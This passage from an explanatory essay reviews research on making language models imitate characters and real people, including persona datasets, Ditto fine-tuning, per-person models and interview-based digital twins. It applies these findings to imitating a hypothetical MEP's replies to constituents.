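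Uehara and Inaba (2025), in *A Persona Dialogue Dataset of Lesser-Known Characters*, tested both using novels from a Japanese self-publishing website. They hired people to mark every line of dialogue and every sentence describing a character in the first ten chapters of each novel. This produced 5,137 dialogues involving 608 characters from 96 novels, 61 of which have no Wikipedia article. GPT-4 then rewrote the descriptions in the first person, in each character's own voice. The novels are public web pages, so some may still have been in the models' training data.

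Uehara and Inaba fine-tuned two small models on about 4,000 dialogues to write a character's next line, given the conversation so far, a description averaging about 390 words, and up to five sample dialogues. They then tested the models on new dialogues, half with characters from the fine-tuning data and half with new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they reflected the description ("persona") and the character's way of speaking ("style").

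| Model | Persona, familiar characters | Persona, new characters | Style, familiar characters | Style, new characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.90 | 4.12 | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 4.49 | 4.44 | 4.55 | 4.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75 | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 4.11 | 3.94 | 4.07 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 4.75 | 4.76 | 4.73 | 4.69 |

Qwen improved about as much on new characters as on familiar ones, so it must have learned mostly general skills. Llama's style score rose by 0.87 for familiar characters and 0.46 for new ones, which suggests that it also learned how particular characters talk. Neither model matched GPT-4o, a much larger model that was given only the prompt, without fine-tuning. A user with access to a strong model may therefore gain little from fine-tuning a weak one.

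It is less clear that fine-tuning taught the models to use the descriptions. Uehara and Inaba asked people to compare the fine-tuned Llama's replies with and without the description in the prompt, keeping the sample dialogues in both cases. For familiar characters, people preferred the replies made with the description by 46 to 31 on persona, with the rest tied. For new characters, the margin was only 3 to 6 dialogues out of 100 on each of three measures, which could easily be chance. The sample dialogues may already have given the model most of the information it needed.

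### Why GPT-4o matched the author better without a description

GPT-4o's replies shared more words with the author's actual lines when it had no description. Removing the description raised its score on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts have in common, from 13.6 to 15.0 on one set of dialogues and from 14.9 to 16.2 on the other. The difference on BERTScore, which compares meaning, was only about 0.1 points.

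Uehara and Inaba suggest that GPT-4o may have treated the description as redundant or conflicting, and that using such material well requires fine-tuning. They also point out that word-overlap measures penalise good replies that are worded differently. For new characters, the model judge did score GPT-4o's replies higher when the description was included, by 0.14 points on persona and 0.11 on style.

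I think the most likely explanation is that models put too much of the description into their replies. One character, a boy called Kyosuke, has learned to hide his feelings and has distrusted adults since his mother died. A model given this description might have him announce his distrust, whereas the author might have him say almost nothing. The announcement would share few words with the author's line, but a judge asked whether the reply reflects the description would probably score it highly. Occhipinti and colleagues saw models copy biographical details in this way. If this is right, GPT-4o's lower word overlap and higher persona scores could have the same cause, and neither is good evidence of fidelity.

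### Fine-tuning on famous characters

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, took the opposite approach with a method they call Ditto. They chose 3,902 characters with Wikipedia articles, most of whom a model would already know something about. The method has three steps:

1. The model reads two characters' profiles and writes questions that one of them could answer and the other couldn't.
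2. With the profile in front of it, the model answers the questions in character.
3. The researchers delete the profile, leaving only a line such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England", and fine-tune the model to give the same answers.

The last step forces the model to rely on its memory. Lu and colleagues tested the resulting models on 100 characters who were not in the fine-tuning data, again with only a brief introduction. A judge had to pick which of four characters the model was playing. With Qwen-72B, the judge's accuracy rose from 54% to 90%, and the score for accurate knowledge rose from 4.92 to 6.64 out of 10. The gains are this large partly because the researchers started with versions of Qwen from which they had removed the role-play training.

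Since the test characters were new, Ditto must have made the model better at recalling what it had already learned, rather than teaching it facts about them. To find out how much such training can help, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models of four sizes on one another's answers. Even small models learned to stay in role, whichever model had written the examples. But when the smallest, with 1.8 billion weights, trained on answers from the 72-billion-weight model, its knowledge score was barely higher than when it trained on its own. Lu and colleagues conclude that what a model already knows about characters sets a limit that better examples can't raise much.

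Ditto would therefore probably help more with the head of state than with the MEP. It could even make the imitation of the MEP worse, because the fine-tuning rewards specific answers whether or not the model learned the facts. The method includes questions the character should decline, but these concern things outside the character's world. They don't train a model to say when it hasn't learned a fact about the MEP, such as where the MEP went to school.

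*ArcANE* also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on arcs and answers from 12 other novels, keeping the description in the prompt. On the two less popular novels, the model's score rose from 51.5 to 65.2 with an arc, and from 39.5 to 46.7 with only the name and chapter. Training on other characters had made the arcs more useful, which is the kind of improvement an imitation of the MEP would need. Some of the improvement may come from learning the style of the reference answers, which were produced by the same process for both sets of novels.

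### Training a separate model for each person

The most direct way to put a person into a model's weights is to train the model only on that person. Shao and colleagues did this for their nine famous figures. They gave GPT-3.5 each figure's profile and had it list scenes that had probably happened, then expand each one into a script with dialogue and the figure's private thoughts. They fine-tuned a separate model with 7 billion weights on each figure's 1,400 to 2,200 scenes. They also added fewer than 100 "protective" scenes in which someone asks about things the figure couldn't know, such as programming, and the figure is confused.

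When GPT-3.5 judged interviews with these small models, they scored about as well as ChatGPT with a written description, though they did worse at reflecting the figures' values. In the example Shao and colleagues give, the protective scenes led the model playing Beethoven to say it didn't understand a question about sorting numbers in Python, which it had answered without them.

The scenes for each figure average about 750,000 words, far more than any Wikipedia page, so GPT-3.5 must have invented most of the detail. Training on so much invented text makes mistakes about a real person likely. Asked about his parents, the model trained to play Beethoven described his mother working as a seamstress to support him in his early years in Vienna. She died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna, though this mistake may not come from one of the invented scenes.

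For the MEP, GPT-3.5 would have started from a biography of a few hundred words and made up almost everything. The fine-tuned model would state these inventions as confidently as the facts, and a user couldn't find and delete them as they could if the text were in a prompt.

### Interviewing the person

None of these methods adds much real information about someone nobody has written about. The alternative is to interview the person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the country's population. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society, and asked follow-up questions. To imitate a participant, a language model read the full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and answered questions as that person.

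The imitations correctly predicted 68.85% of participants' answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. Participants also answered the questions again two weeks later and gave the same answer 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{imitation's accuracy}}{\text{person's consistency}} = \frac{0.6885}{0.8125} \approx 0.85$$

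The widely quoted 85% is adjusted for how consistently people repeat their own answers, so it doesn't mean that the imitations gave the right answer 85% of the time. The adjustment is reasonable, because an imitation shouldn't have to predict someone's answers better than the person can repeat them. But it makes the result sound closer to perfect than it is, since many survey questions have one very common answer.

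In a revision of November 2026, Park and colleagues repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and reported how well such simple guesses do.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Basic demographics, such as age, race and political ideology | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other surveys | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the surveys | 72.8% |
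| A smaller model fine-tuned on participants' interviews and surveys | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always giving the most common answer would earn a normalised accuracy of 75%, so a more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% each method closes. Demographics close about 5% of it, the interview closes half, and the interview and surveys together close two thirds. Demographics were thus of little use for predicting these private citizens' answers, whereas an MEP's party label predicts many of her votes.

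Much less than two hours of interview may be enough. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A real 24-minute interview might do worse, because the remaining fifth still sampled everything the person had talked about. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the model was relying almost entirely on what people said rather than how they said it. The interviews directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

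### Where digital twins fall short

Researchers call imitations of specific people digital twins. Park and colleagues repeated several tests from a critique of such twins by Peng et al. (not the Peng and Chen study of removing names). One test checks whether a twin resembles the person or just the model's default. A twin built from demographics matched the answer of a model with no information about the person 75% of the time, and matched the person's actual answer only 61% of the time. The twins were more individual with the interview and surveys, matching the model's default answer 64% of the time and the person's answer 73% of the time.

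The interviews did not help the twins predict decisions about money. Participants had played five economic games with real payments, including one where they chose how much to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The twins tended to act too much like people maximising their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake.

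The twins also exaggerated the effects of experiments. Participants had taken part in five studies that compared, for instance, reactions to intentional and unintentional harm. Twins with both kinds of material typically overestimated the effects by a factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for twins given only demographics. Even with the smaller error, anyone using the twins to plan a real experiment would recruit far too few people. The researchers' Stanford HAI policy brief on the original study, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, states that current systems have some distance to go before people can rely on them.

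Still, this is the best available evidence on imitating people absent from the training data. It covers opinions and personality much better than manner, because nobody tested whether the twins wrote like the participants.

### What to supply for the MEP

A sentence in the profile answers the question about school, but no profile will cover every such question, so the prompt should also instruct the model to reply that it has no information when that is the case. A system like RoleFact could check the facts in each reply against the official biography before anyone sends it.

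For the bill on driving licences, the most useful additions to her party label would be the occasions when she voted against her group, with dates and her stated reasons. If her views have changed, a few lines tracing how they changed could stop the model from quoting a position she has abandoned. Her office could also interview her for half an hour. Even if she never mentions driving licences, the model could reason from a remark about growing up in a village with two buses a day. She might give the interviewer the party line, as politicians often do. And as the economic games suggest, even an honest interview may be a weak guide to how she votes when her party pressures her.

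For the letter about late trains, Uehara and Inaba's results suggest giving the model real samples of her writing and only a little biography, because it might work irrelevant details into the reply. The samples should cover a range of subjects, because varied samples worked better in Wang, Tripto and colleagues' study of ordinary writers and give the model less to copy. Only her office has her past letters to voters, and it could also use them to test the imitation. It would keep a few letters out of the samples, give the model the complaints they answered, and ask her staff which replies are hers.
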